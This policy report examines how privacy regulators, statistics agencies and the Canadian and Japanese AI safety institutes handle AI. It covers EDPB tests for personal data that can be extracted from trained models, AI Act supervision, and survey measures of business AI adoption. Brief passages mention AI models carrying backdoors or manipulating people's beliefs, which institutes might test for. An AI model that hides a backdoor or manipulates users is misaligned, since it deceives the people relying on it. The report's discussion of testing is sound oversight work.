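The Garante's slower, more formal action against OpenAI failed. In December 2024 the regulator announced a €15 million fine for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for not informing users properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also required OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

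The Court of Rome decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026)). Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main EU base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the breach, but it had set one up in Ireland by the time the Garante fined it. PPC Land called the OpenAI fine the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch, although the Garante also fined the maker of the Replika companion chatbot €5 million in 2025.

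After nearly three years, the court had therefore still not decided the main question, whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. The emergency order had at least changed the product within a month.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Ireland's data protection authority leads many cases against AI developers because the developers have their EU headquarters there. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop. On 4 September, the day that case ended, the Irish authority sent four questions to the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities.

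- Does a model trained on personal data always count as anonymous, and if not, how can a developer show that it does?
- How can a developer show that it had a "legitimate interest" in using personal data to build a model, which would spare it from asking for consent?
- How can a company show the same for running the model afterwards?
- If a developer used data unlawfully in training, may anyone go on using the model?

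The data protection authorities had no common position on whether AI models contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued that large language models don't store personal data at all. This matters because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, as Velli (2024) points out. If a model is anonymous, nobody can use the GDPR to demand that its developer remove their details from it.

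The EDPB had eight weeks to reply and gave itself six more because the subject was complex. It adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* on 17 December 2024. The Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because training can leave personal information "absorbed" in a model's weights. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody could extract that person's data from the model itself, and very unlikely that the data could come out in answers to queries, whether or not the user was looking for it. The Board wants authorities to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

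Some models fail automatically, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice. For the rest, an authority has to examine how the developer made the model and how well it resists attack. The developer might have excluded certain websites, filtered out names, or used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's record much affects the result.

In a membership inference attack, a tester tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. In a model inversion attack, the tester tries to reconstruct training data from the model's responses. The Board also warned that passing these tests shows resistance only to the attacks the testers tried. A model that the public can use needs tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can reach.

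The developer must produce this evidence. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the safeguards worked, it may conclude that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. This helps authorities with small teams, because their staff don't have to extract names from the model themselves. But staff do need to judge whether the company's tests were rigorous enough, much as the AI Office has to judge its contractors' results.

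The Board set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Using the data must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive method would work. And people's rights must not outweigh the interest, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably have expected this use of their data. Additional safeguards can allow the developer to meet this last condition.

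The consequences of unlawful training depend on who uses the model and whether it still contains personal data. If the original developer keeps using a model that contains such data, the authority has to judge each case on its facts. A different company that deploys the model should check how the developer built it. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. In that case, an authority could punish the developer for the training but have no grounds under the GDPR to take the model away.

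### What developers and governments did with the answer

The Board had issued neither a general ban nor a general permission, so both sides could cite its opinion. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on European adults' public posts, and cited the opinion as confirmation that its original plans had been legal. A month later a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to block the training.

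The CNIL turned the opinion into a technical project called PANAME, announced in June 2025. It is a partnership with France's cybersecurity agency and others to build software that tests whether a model reveals personal data. These tests resemble AISI's attacks on safeguards.

National governments want to replace much of the case-by-case reasoning with a rule. In October 2026 the Council, which represents them, backed a change to the GDPR, proposed by the Commission the year before, that would treat training AI on personal data as a legitimate interest (Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026)). The privacy group noyb objected that the change would cover people who had never been customers of an AI company and data they had entered decades ago. The Council must still agree a text with the European Parliament. A single rule would spare developers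 from justifying themselves to authorities that may disagree. But if it passes in this form, legislators will have knowingly overruled the privacy authorities' test, rather than failed to consult them.

### The contest to supervise the AI Act

A Bundestag paper on the German bill notes that the AI Act gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to choose at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on sale. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) asked governments to choose its members, the national data protection authorities, for this role, arguing that they already had experience of AI that uses personal data (McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*). Germany's federal and state privacy authorities had already asked for the role themselves (Heise's *EU data protectionists want to take control of the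 AI regulation*).

The Act supported part of the request. PPC Land's *EDPB recommends DPAs as AI market surveillance authorities* reports that the Board cited Article 74(8), which covers high-risk AI used in policing, migration and border control, the courts and elections. For these uses, a government must choose either its data protection authority or, as Germany did, another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

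| | Germany | Italy | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks | ACN, the national cybersecurity agency | Ten authorities, with the privacy authority taking the largest share |
| Policing, migration and similar uses | Independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur; state-chosen bodies for state agencies | Privacy authority, in the July 2026 draft | Privacy authority, except for the courts |
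| Privacy authority's wider role | Others must involve it where its work is affected | Cooperation with the other supervisors, in the July 2026 draft | Banned practices, transparency rules and most other high-risk uses |
| Position in law | Act published 28 July 2026 | Decree in force from 23 October 2026 | Draft bill put out for consultation in April 2026 |

Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) puts the agency's president and vice-presidents in charge of the independent chamber. They may not take instructions, and the staff they borrow from the agency answer only to them while working for the chamber. However, most German police belong to the states, and each state decides who supervises its own public bodies, so a state could still give that job to its privacy authority.

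The German arrangement is weakest on the government's own systems. Supervisors can't fine public bodies. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the rules, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to act. If the two don't agree by the deadline the Bundesnetzagentur sets, the case passes to the ministry, which could then be judging software used by its own tax officials. The Dutch privacy authority, by contrast, was free to fine the Dutch tax administration.

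Italy chose its two main AI authorities, ACN and the digital agency AgID, in a law of September 2025, so the Garante could comment only on the details when the government asked for its opinion on the draft decree in July 2026. The Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) approved the draft on several conditions. The Garante wanted the power to issue guidelines in its own area, like the other authorities, and a place in Italy's test environment for new AI systems whenever a project used personal data. The draft had left it out of the test environment, contrary to the AI Act. The government adopted Legislative Decree 179 in October, and it took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*.

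The Dutch cabinet asked the privacy authority's algorithm unit and the digital infrastructure inspectorate how to organise supervision before it decided, and it adopted most of their advice, according to its April letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). This is one of the clearer cases of a government using its experts, though the letter doesn't list the points the cabinet rejected, and members of the PRO party asked for them. The advisers also had an interest in the outcome, since both organisations gained new powers.

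### Inspecting algorithms or checking products

The privacy authorities could cite past cases as relevant experience. The Dutch childcare investigation required staff to find out which characteristics a government algorithm used and why using them was illegal, which is much of what a supervisor of high-risk AI has to do. Privacy authorities are also independent of ministers, which matters because the most sensitive uses covered by the AI Act are mostly by governments.

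However, the AI Act works largely like product-safety law. Manufacturers document a system, assess it against the requirements, and correct or withdraw it if it fails, a process familiar to authorities that check machines or radio equipment. A privacy regulator might also judge every system by how it handles personal data. An AI component in a lift can be dangerous without using any personal data, and a company can process exam candidates' data lawfully and still sell software that marks them badly. The German industry association Bitkom called the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur pragmatic because responsibility for AI was already spread across many federal, state and sectoral bodies.

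The Dutch plan is meant to keep the privacy authority's experience while limiting the effect of its narrow focus on privacy. The authority would run its AI Act work in a separate branch, equal to the one for GDPR work, and a designated board member would have to agree to any decision under the AI Act. This might stop privacy lawyers from dominating, but it would also make it harder for the two branches to share their few technologists.

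Market regulators need new specialists too. According to a Bundestag paper, Germany's upper house, which represents the states, warned that the states would need additional expertise to enforce the Act's bans, and asked the government to consider giving the job to one federal body. In the Netherlands, members of several parties asked whether the ten authorities had enough technical expertise and money, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026). The cabinet had said that it might pay for the work by reordering existing priorities, and that the bill could go to parliament only once it was fully funded. Italy's draft decree was meant to add no costs, but the Garante replied that its funding was already insufficient.

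### Privacy technologists and frontier models

None of these decisions gives a national authority much say over frontier models, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. The EDPB offered to help. After its July 2024 statement, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli wrote to it at the request of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, and the EDPB replied that it valued the chance to work with the Office. This exchange shows that the two bodies were in contact, but not that their contact led to any decision about a model. The four risks that companies must always assess under the Commission's code of practice don't include privacy.

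There is a small sign that Dutch ministers use their privacy authority's expertise. On 12 February 2026 the authority warned of serious security risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw, which can act on a user's computer and accounts. Ministers cited the warning when they answered parliamentary questions about powerful models (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The authority had published early enough for ministers to use the warning, on a subject close to frontier AI, and both texts are public. But the warning appears in a footnote, and the answer goes on to describe duties that EU law already placed on companies.

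In September, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, a Dutch senator asked five members of the government which Dutch and European bodies could detect, investigate and stop a dangerous autonomous AI system (Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). The senator's opening references included newspaper articles, OpenAI's own account, outside evaluators and a joint report by the intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator, but not the privacy authority's warning about the security of AI agents.

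Privacy technologists could offer a test for extractable personal data, which is most useful before a developer releases a model's weights, while only the developer and any invited evaluators have them. The Board told authorities to consider attacks by people with direct access to a model as well as by those who only send it queries. After an open-weight release everyone has that access, and no regulator can recall the copies. The CNIL's testing project could supply a method to the AI Office, whose safety unit has a strong bias towards cybersecurity.

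The authorities' independence could also matter. The PRO members asked whether the Commission's supervision of the largest models would be vulnerable to lobbying and to pressure from Washington during trade talks. National privacy authorities don't negotiate trade, and the Garante acted against ChatGPT without waiting for Brussels. But the Rome judgment showed that a company with an Irish office can take most of that freedom away, leaving the decision to the authority in Dublin.

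## Statistics agencies and the evidence on AI in the economy

Unlike a privacy regulator, a statistics agency cannot order an AI company to stop using someone's data, so it affects policy only when officials read and use its figures. Some of its AI experts use machine learning to process the agency's data, and others measure how far AI has spread through the economy and how it is affecting jobs.

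### Coding injury reports by machine

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, surveys employers about injuries and illnesses at work. It collects more than 200,000 short written descriptions a year (Oh 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). To count the cases, BLS assigns each description six codes, one for the worker's job and five for the injury. For a cleaner who slipped on a wet gym floor and fractured an arm, the codes are janitor, fracture, arm, fall, wet floor and no secondary cause.

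According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, staff read and coded every case until 2014. Software now assigns most of the codes.

1. BLS trains a model on old cases that people have already coded. By 2017 it had about 1.3 million of them.
2. For each new case, the model estimates how likely every possible code is to be right.
3. If the likeliest code scores above a set threshold, BLS accepts it. Otherwise a person chooses the code.
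4. Staff keep back a sample of cases and recheck the model against them, in case something unexpected has made it less accurate.

According to Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the team chose the threshold by testing values between 0 and 100 per cent to see which gave the best codes overall.

To compare a neural network with manual coding of worker injuries, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics needed a set of correct answers. It took 1,000 old cases, hid the original codes and gave each case to three experts in different regions. Any two of them agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, so specialists in the national office settled the differences. Measure (2017) reported in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* that, judged against these answers, the network made 39 per cent fewer errors than the old manual process. It still got about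 30 per cent of the "event" codes wrong, compared with nearly half for the manual process.

In 2014 the software assigned 26 per cent of the job codes and none of the others. In 2023 it assigned between 72 and 89 per cent, depending on the type of code, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The share has sometimes fallen sharply, as it did between 2019 and 2020, when it dropped from 71 to 50 per cent for codes identifying the object that caused the injury. BLS doesn't explain the falls in its table, but Measure had warned that a new classification system could force a return to manual coding until the agency had enough new examples.

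These statisticians know how to build an answer key for testing a model, identify its low-confidence predictions and keep testing it after it goes into use. Agencies that buy AI need the same skills. FEMA, for example, signed a contract under which it couldn't require tests after the award. There is no public sign that purchasing departments or CAISI have asked the BLS team for help.

### The Census Bureau's question about AI

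The main official figure for AI use by American businesses comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau, which like CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, has a sample of 1.2 million businesses and sends the survey to about 200,000 of them every two weeks. Each round in late 2025 drew about 20,000 responses, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. That is about one in ten of the businesses surveyed, so the figure could be wrong if those that respond use AI more or less than those that don't.

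From September 2023 the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7 per cent said yes, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau chose this cautious wording to capture significant uses rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. But a manufacturer that used AI only for its marketing could truthfully answer no. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an article by the payments company Ramp, pointed out that a software firm might not know how to answer, since it doesn't make goods as a factory does.

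In November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions". The measured rate rose at once from about 10 to 17 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, which let firms report uses in marketing, administration and finance that they had previously left out.

By then the old figures had misled some readers. According to economists at the St. Louis Fed, several early papers took them as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. Willison (2026) recalls in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the investment company Apollo published a chart of the Census data in September 2025 that seemed to show AI use falling at large companies. Under the new wording, the rate of AI use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent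 in October.

### Renaming AI in the middle of a survey

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026 because President Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Trump signed the order on 29 September and the bureau began using the new wording on 19 October, so it had less than three weeks to test the change. The survey now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains in brackets that this was formerly called AI.

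*The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) reports that the order defines super intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of AI, so the survey should still be measuring the same thing. But *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write adverts might reasonably answer no when asked about using it.

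The new name's effect looks small so far. In the last round under the old name, 24.6 per cent of businesses said they used AI. A table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.2 and 25.0 per cent for the next two rounds. The rate had been rising by about half a point per round since July, so the new name may have lowered it by about half a point. But the rate also fell by 1.4 points between two rounds last winter, with no change in wording.

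The share of businesses that don't know whether they use AI has also risen, from 10–11 per cent in late 2025 to 13.9 per cent in data that IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported in December. IBTimes UK noted that nobody had established a link between the rise and the new name.

### Britain, Canada and the rest of Europe

In late December 2025, 25 per cent of British businesses used some form of AI, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). The American figure for the same weeks was 17.7 per cent. Among firms with ten or more employees, the Office for National Statistics put the British rate at about 35 per cent by June 2026, up from about 12 per cent in September 2023.

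But British firms aren't necessarily ahead, because the British survey counts a firm as using AI if it uses at least one technology on a list. A list can remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget. The EU's survey also lists technologies, eight in all. The St. Louis Fed's economists found that European firms were on average five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it for production. If the same ratio applied in the United States, about 34 per cent of American firms would have been using AI in early 2025. Later that year, the rate from the revised Census question was half that. The economists suspect that the question's short list of examples still misses some uses, although American firms may also split their AI use between production and other purposes differently from European firms.

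Statistics Canada asks about AI used to produce goods or deliver services, much like the old American question, but over the past 12 months instead of two weeks. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2 per cent of Canadian businesses said yes, up from 6.1 per cent a year earlier. The American rate was then about 9 per cent. A firm that tried AI once and gave it up months before the survey would count only in the Canadian figure, so the two rates don't show which country was ahead.

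### Official figures and company data

More than half of American businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This is about twice the Census rate for that month. The higher figure appears to come from Ramp, which can see what its customers buy.

Ramp's payment records leave out firms that use only free AI tools, which should make its rate lower than the official one. Its rate is higher, most likely because Ramp's customers aren't typical. A young technology company is more likely than a family-run garage both to use a new payments service and to buy AI. Census statisticians use a sample meant to represent all employers, including businesses like the garage.

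The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI analyse conversations with their chatbots and publish data on which tasks people use them for. The data is far more detailed about tasks than a yes-or-no question about the past two weeks, but each company's data covers only its own users. Counting conversations also gives more weight to heavy users. In November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12 per cent used it daily, according to a survey that Allen cites. A hundred conversations could come from a hundred firms or from one programmer, so developers' data can't show what share of businesses use AI.

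Even surveys of the same economy in the same few months gave very different rates.

| What the survey measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI, Census survey | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same survey, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers whose firm used AI, from a survey of executives | November 2025 | 78% |

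Allen thinks most of the variation comes from what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they use AI the most. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore gives a much lower rate of AI use than one that counts workers.

But weighting by employment explains less than a quarter of the gap between 18 and 78 per cent. Census economists Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that it raises the rate in their survey only to 32 per cent. Much of the rest probably depends on who responds and how they read the question. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that people who answer the Census survey may think it asks only about substantial use.

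Officials should choose a figure that fits their decision. The Census rate suits a programme to help small firms adopt AI, because most firms are small. The worker survey is more useful for deciding how many people need training.

### What the AI Action Plan produced

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave federal agencies two tasks related to AI and the labour market. BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, were to study AI's effect on the labour market with data they already collected. They could then publish analysis of AI adoption, job creation, displacement and wages. The Labor Department was to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to lead this work. *Just-released White House AI Action Plan* (2025), a post to a data users' forum, reproduces these parts of the plan.

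On the first task, the most relevant new data come from the Census Bureau, which added extra AI questions to its business survey from November 2025 to February 2026 and released the results in May (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). In the answers Tabarrok quotes, about 2.3 per cent of firms reported that AI had increased their total employment over the past six months, 2.0 per cent reported a decrease and 95.7 per cent reported no change. Bonney and colleagues used the extra questions to study which business functions and tasks involved AI.

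The Action Plan may not have caused any of this. The bureau had asked the same employment question two years earlier and got nearly the same answers, so it might have asked again without the plan.

The employment results also give a company that hired one person because of AI the same weight as one that dismissed a thousand. The question is about changes within existing firms, so it misses hiring by new AI companies, and it doesn't cover wages. Still, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a separate survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, had similar results. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

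The hub has been slower. An official told FedScoop that the Labor Department had done a lot of work on collecting data for it and was prioritizing private partners with useful data. But in July 2026, a year after the plan, the government's *AI Workforce Hub* page still described the hub in the future tense. Congress could give the project firmer support. Two bills would also bring AI measurement together in such a hub, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

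The Census Bureau has proposed more questions about AI's economic effects. In September it opened another 30 days of public comment on them, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

### Who cites the figures

The Action Plan gave the Census survey as an example of data that agencies should use. In the Federal Reserve note, Allen also relies on it, along with the worker and executive surveys, and calls it the best source for the share of businesses using AI. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) instead begins with the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, because tracing job losses to AI first requires knowing who is unemployed.

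Official publications are starting to include private data as well. The St. Louis Fed put the payments figure on its public data site four months after its economists explained why the Census rate was low.

None of these citations shows that a figure changed a decision. There may be little for policymakers to act on yet, since Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* found the evidence on AI's current effect on jobs inconclusive. But GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* notes that some AI developers warn of large effects within one to five years, so a reliable data series that starts before any such effects would be valuable.

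Statistics agencies have even less connection to frontier AI policy. Trump's June order on testing frontier models lists none of them among the agencies to consult. When officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days later, the Census survey could have given them only a rough idea of the damage, because its regular question covers whether a firm uses AI but not which company's AI it uses. Payment data could have helped more, because a card statement names the seller.

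Of the report's four questions, the statisticians do best on whether outsiders can check how policymakers use their evidence. The survey's questions and results are public, so anyone can compare them with a policy that cites them.

### Pressure on the agencies

That openness is less useful if politicians influence how agencies produce the figures. On 1 August 2025, Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that she had manipulated the numbers. About a week earlier, the Action Plan had given BLS a leading role in studying AI and jobs. McEntarfer's successors will have to report any job losses from AI, a technology the administration is promoting.

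The Census Bureau has also lost staff and independence. The government-wide hiring freeze of 2025 halted at least three local population counts in fast-growing communities, according to the American Statistical Association. The administration later granted temporary waivers, which let the bureau resume two special counts and hire about 1,500 field workers for a test of the next census. In September 2025 the administration made George Cook, a political appointee at the Commerce Department, the bureau's acting director.

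Another executive order had altered the bureau's questions before the change to "super intelligence." NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* reported that, according to former director Robert Santos, the bureau had moved to remove questions about gender identity from at least three surveys after an order on the subject.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted the agencies' statistical methods. Published tables can reveal facts about individual people or firms, especially in small places, so statisticians often add small random changes to the numbers. The department's order bans this technique. The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) dates the order to 4 June. According to APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, the order leaves the Census Bureau and BEA with two of the oldest and crudest methods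 of protecting confidentiality.

The Census Project's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the department issued the order without the usual public review or expert peer review. The law doesn't require public comment on internal orders of this kind. The available evidence suggests that the department decided a technical question without consulting enough of its own specialists' peers, much as other officials later bypassed CAISI.

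The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a "positive shift" in how the agency balances confidentiality, accuracy and the availability of data, though it acknowledges that the order will involve trade-offs and affect resources. There is a reasonable case for the change, since random noise can make figures for small areas less accurate. But without noise, the bureau may have to merge or withhold more results, which could leave researchers with less detail on AI use in small industries.

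One exception is the bureau's data linking workers to their employers, which could help researchers see whether firms that adopt AI later cut staff. Some states require added noise before they share the unemployment insurance records behind these data, so the bureau will keep using noise in these data until it has updated its agreements with those states.

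## Canada and Japan: AI institutes built on existing public bodies

Canada and Japan funded AI research long before either had an AI safety institute. Since 2017 the Canadian government has invested C$3 billion in AI research, talent and research computing, according to its industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2025). Both governments founded their institutes in 2024 and attached them to organisations they already funded. Britain, by contrast, set up AISI as a new body with its own testers and pay scale.

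| | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2024 | February 2024 |
| Works through | The research institute CIFAR and the National Research Council | The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) and four other research bodies |
| Money | C$50 million over five years | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion, in two supplementary budgets |
| Staff | No comparable headcount, because grants pay university researchers | 31 in April 2026, including people who also hold posts elsewhere |
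| Secondees | Exchanges with AISI under discussion | 13 ministry officials requested |
| Published tests | Joint exercises with other institutes | The same exercises, and a free testing tool |

### How Canada divided the work

The Canadian AI Safety Institute works through two organisations, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the institute. CIFAR, a non-profit in Toronto, gives grants to university researchers. The National Research Council, which runs the federal government's laboratories, works on projects the government chooses.

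The first ten projects received small grants of C$100,000 each (iNFOnews, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). One, led by Yoshua Bengio, studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Another looks for ways to stop models memorising private information, a problem that also concerned Europe's privacy regulators. The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). CIFAR also administers C$162.2 million over several years for the salaries and laboratories of leading AI professors (The Logic, 2026).

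A grant of C$100,000 might pay a junior researcher for a year or so. That is enough to develop a new way of testing models, but not nearly enough to fund weeks of compute-heavy attacks on a frontier model. Professors also choose their own questions and publish when they are ready, which may be too late for a minister who needs an answer within days. The National Research Council's staff are better placed for urgent work because they are already on the public payroll.

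Canada relies on Britain for testing. In July 2025 the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR joined the UK AISI's fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. CIFAR later committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects through the fund (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The two governments renewed their partnership in October 2026 and promised to share information on frontier models' risks and abilities. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes the governments as "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so joint work on a model was still only a possibility.

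### A law written before the consultation

Canada's industry department also wrote the country's first AI bill. In June 2022 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations the department would write later. The department, which promotes Canada's AI industry, also planned to house the new AI and Data Commissioner.

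The department held no public consultation on AIDA before presenting it. When the House of Commons industry committee began hearings in September 2023, academics, unions and civil society groups complained about this, and some asked MPs to withdraw AIDA and start again. Champagne answered that the government had held more than 300 meetings about the bill, but these took place after he had presented it, and most were with businesses. The meetings could improve the text but came too late to help decide what kind of law Canada needed.

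Philippe Dufresne became Privacy Commissioner eleven days after the bill reached Parliament, so he could only comment on an existing draft. He recommended that companies assess the effects on privacy before any high-risk use of personal data, including in AI. His office had already dealt with AI in 2021, when it found that Clearview AI broke Canadian law by collecting billions of photographs of faces for its recognition software.

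ChatGPT came out five months after the bill. In November 2023 Champagne sent the committee amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for makers of general-purpose models, so much of the bill's substance arrived after the hearings had started. The 2024 budget set aside C$5.1 million for the commissioner's office to begin enforcing the act. But the committee had not finished its work when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, killed the bill by ending the parliamentary session in January 2025.

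In October 2025, Evan Solomon, who had become Canada's first AI minister that May, gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy while a task force of outside experts drew up advice. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded, and officials used AI models to help sort the answers. Civil society groups objected that a month was too short, but unlike with AIDA, people could comment before the government had settled its policy.

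Canada's national AI strategy came out in June 2026. CIFAR's president responded by asking for sustained, long-term investment in CIFAR's research chairs (Toope (2026), in *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy*). CIFAR advises on AI policy and also receives much of the money spent under it. Britain's AISI has a similar interest in its own budget, but CIFAR is outside government and can lobby openly.

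### Scoring the government's own systems

Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, has sorted AI systems by risk since 2019. It requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people.

1. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, the data it uses, and how badly and permanently a wrong decision could hurt someone.
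2. The answers produce a risk score, which puts the system at one of four levels. Level I is a score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum, and level IV is anything over 75 per cent.
3. A second set of questions covers safeguards. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points, the tool cuts the risk score by 15 per cent.
4. The level determines the department's duties. From level II upwards, somebody independent must review the system, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.
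5. The department publishes the result.

Suppose a system scores 55 per cent, which is level III. Strong safeguards lower the score to about 47 per cent, which is level II, and the department may then let the software decide without a person. The officials who want to use the system fill in both sets of answers, so a few generous answers can remove the requirement for a person to be involved in the decision.

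Outsiders can challenge the published results, but only for systems that departments have assessed. In 2024 researchers at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools in the federal government, and departments had published far fewer assessments. Some of the tools were pilots or played no part in decisions about people, so the gap doesn't show how many departments broke the rule. National security systems are exempt.

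The Treasury Board staff who wrote the rule have also carried out the main reviews of it. Canada's Auditor General came closer to an independent check in an October 2025 audit of the tax agency's call centres. Auditors asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. Six questions are too few to give a reliable error rate, but these auditors, unlike GAO's, tested the system.

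The industry department could have borrowed from this work when it drafted AIDA. It left "high-impact" undefined while the government was using a four-level risk test every day, though a test designed for benefit and visa decisions would have needed changes for private companies. The test would have been less useful for frontier models. Its questionnaire covers what a department will use a system for, so it can't show whether the underlying model could help somebody attack a power station.

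### Japan's institute inside another agency

Japan's AI Safety Institute connects 12 ministries and agencies, including those for defence, health and agriculture, with five public research bodies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). One of the five, IPA, promotes digital skills and cybersecurity and houses the institute's secretariat. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director assesses its projects. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

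On paper, this gives Japan's testers better links to policymakers than almost any other institute has. But the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April draft plan for strengthening the institute, acknowledges that it had neither the people nor the equipment to build testing tools or run evaluations itself. It also could not direct the national laboratories, so it used what they produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made data sets for checking models' answers in Japanese, and the AI institute gave them to other countries under its own name.

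The institute's annual report lists a free testing tool, released in September 2025, among its main achievements. According to the Cabinet Office, the institute hired the electronics company NEC and others to develop a tool of this kind and then published it under its own name. The tool is useful to companies that can't write their own tests, but it is little evidence of whether the institute's staff could examine a model that no one outside its developer had seen.

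The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan's AI Safety Institute had produced only guides for companies, and had not looked for backdoors in models or tested whether the models might try to manipulate people's beliefs. It blamed a shortage of people and money. The institute's own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published a week earlier, also blames the institute's structure and limits on civil service pay. It calls the institute a "virtual organization" that finds it hard to act quickly because its members follow different rules on handling information and there are several layers of management.

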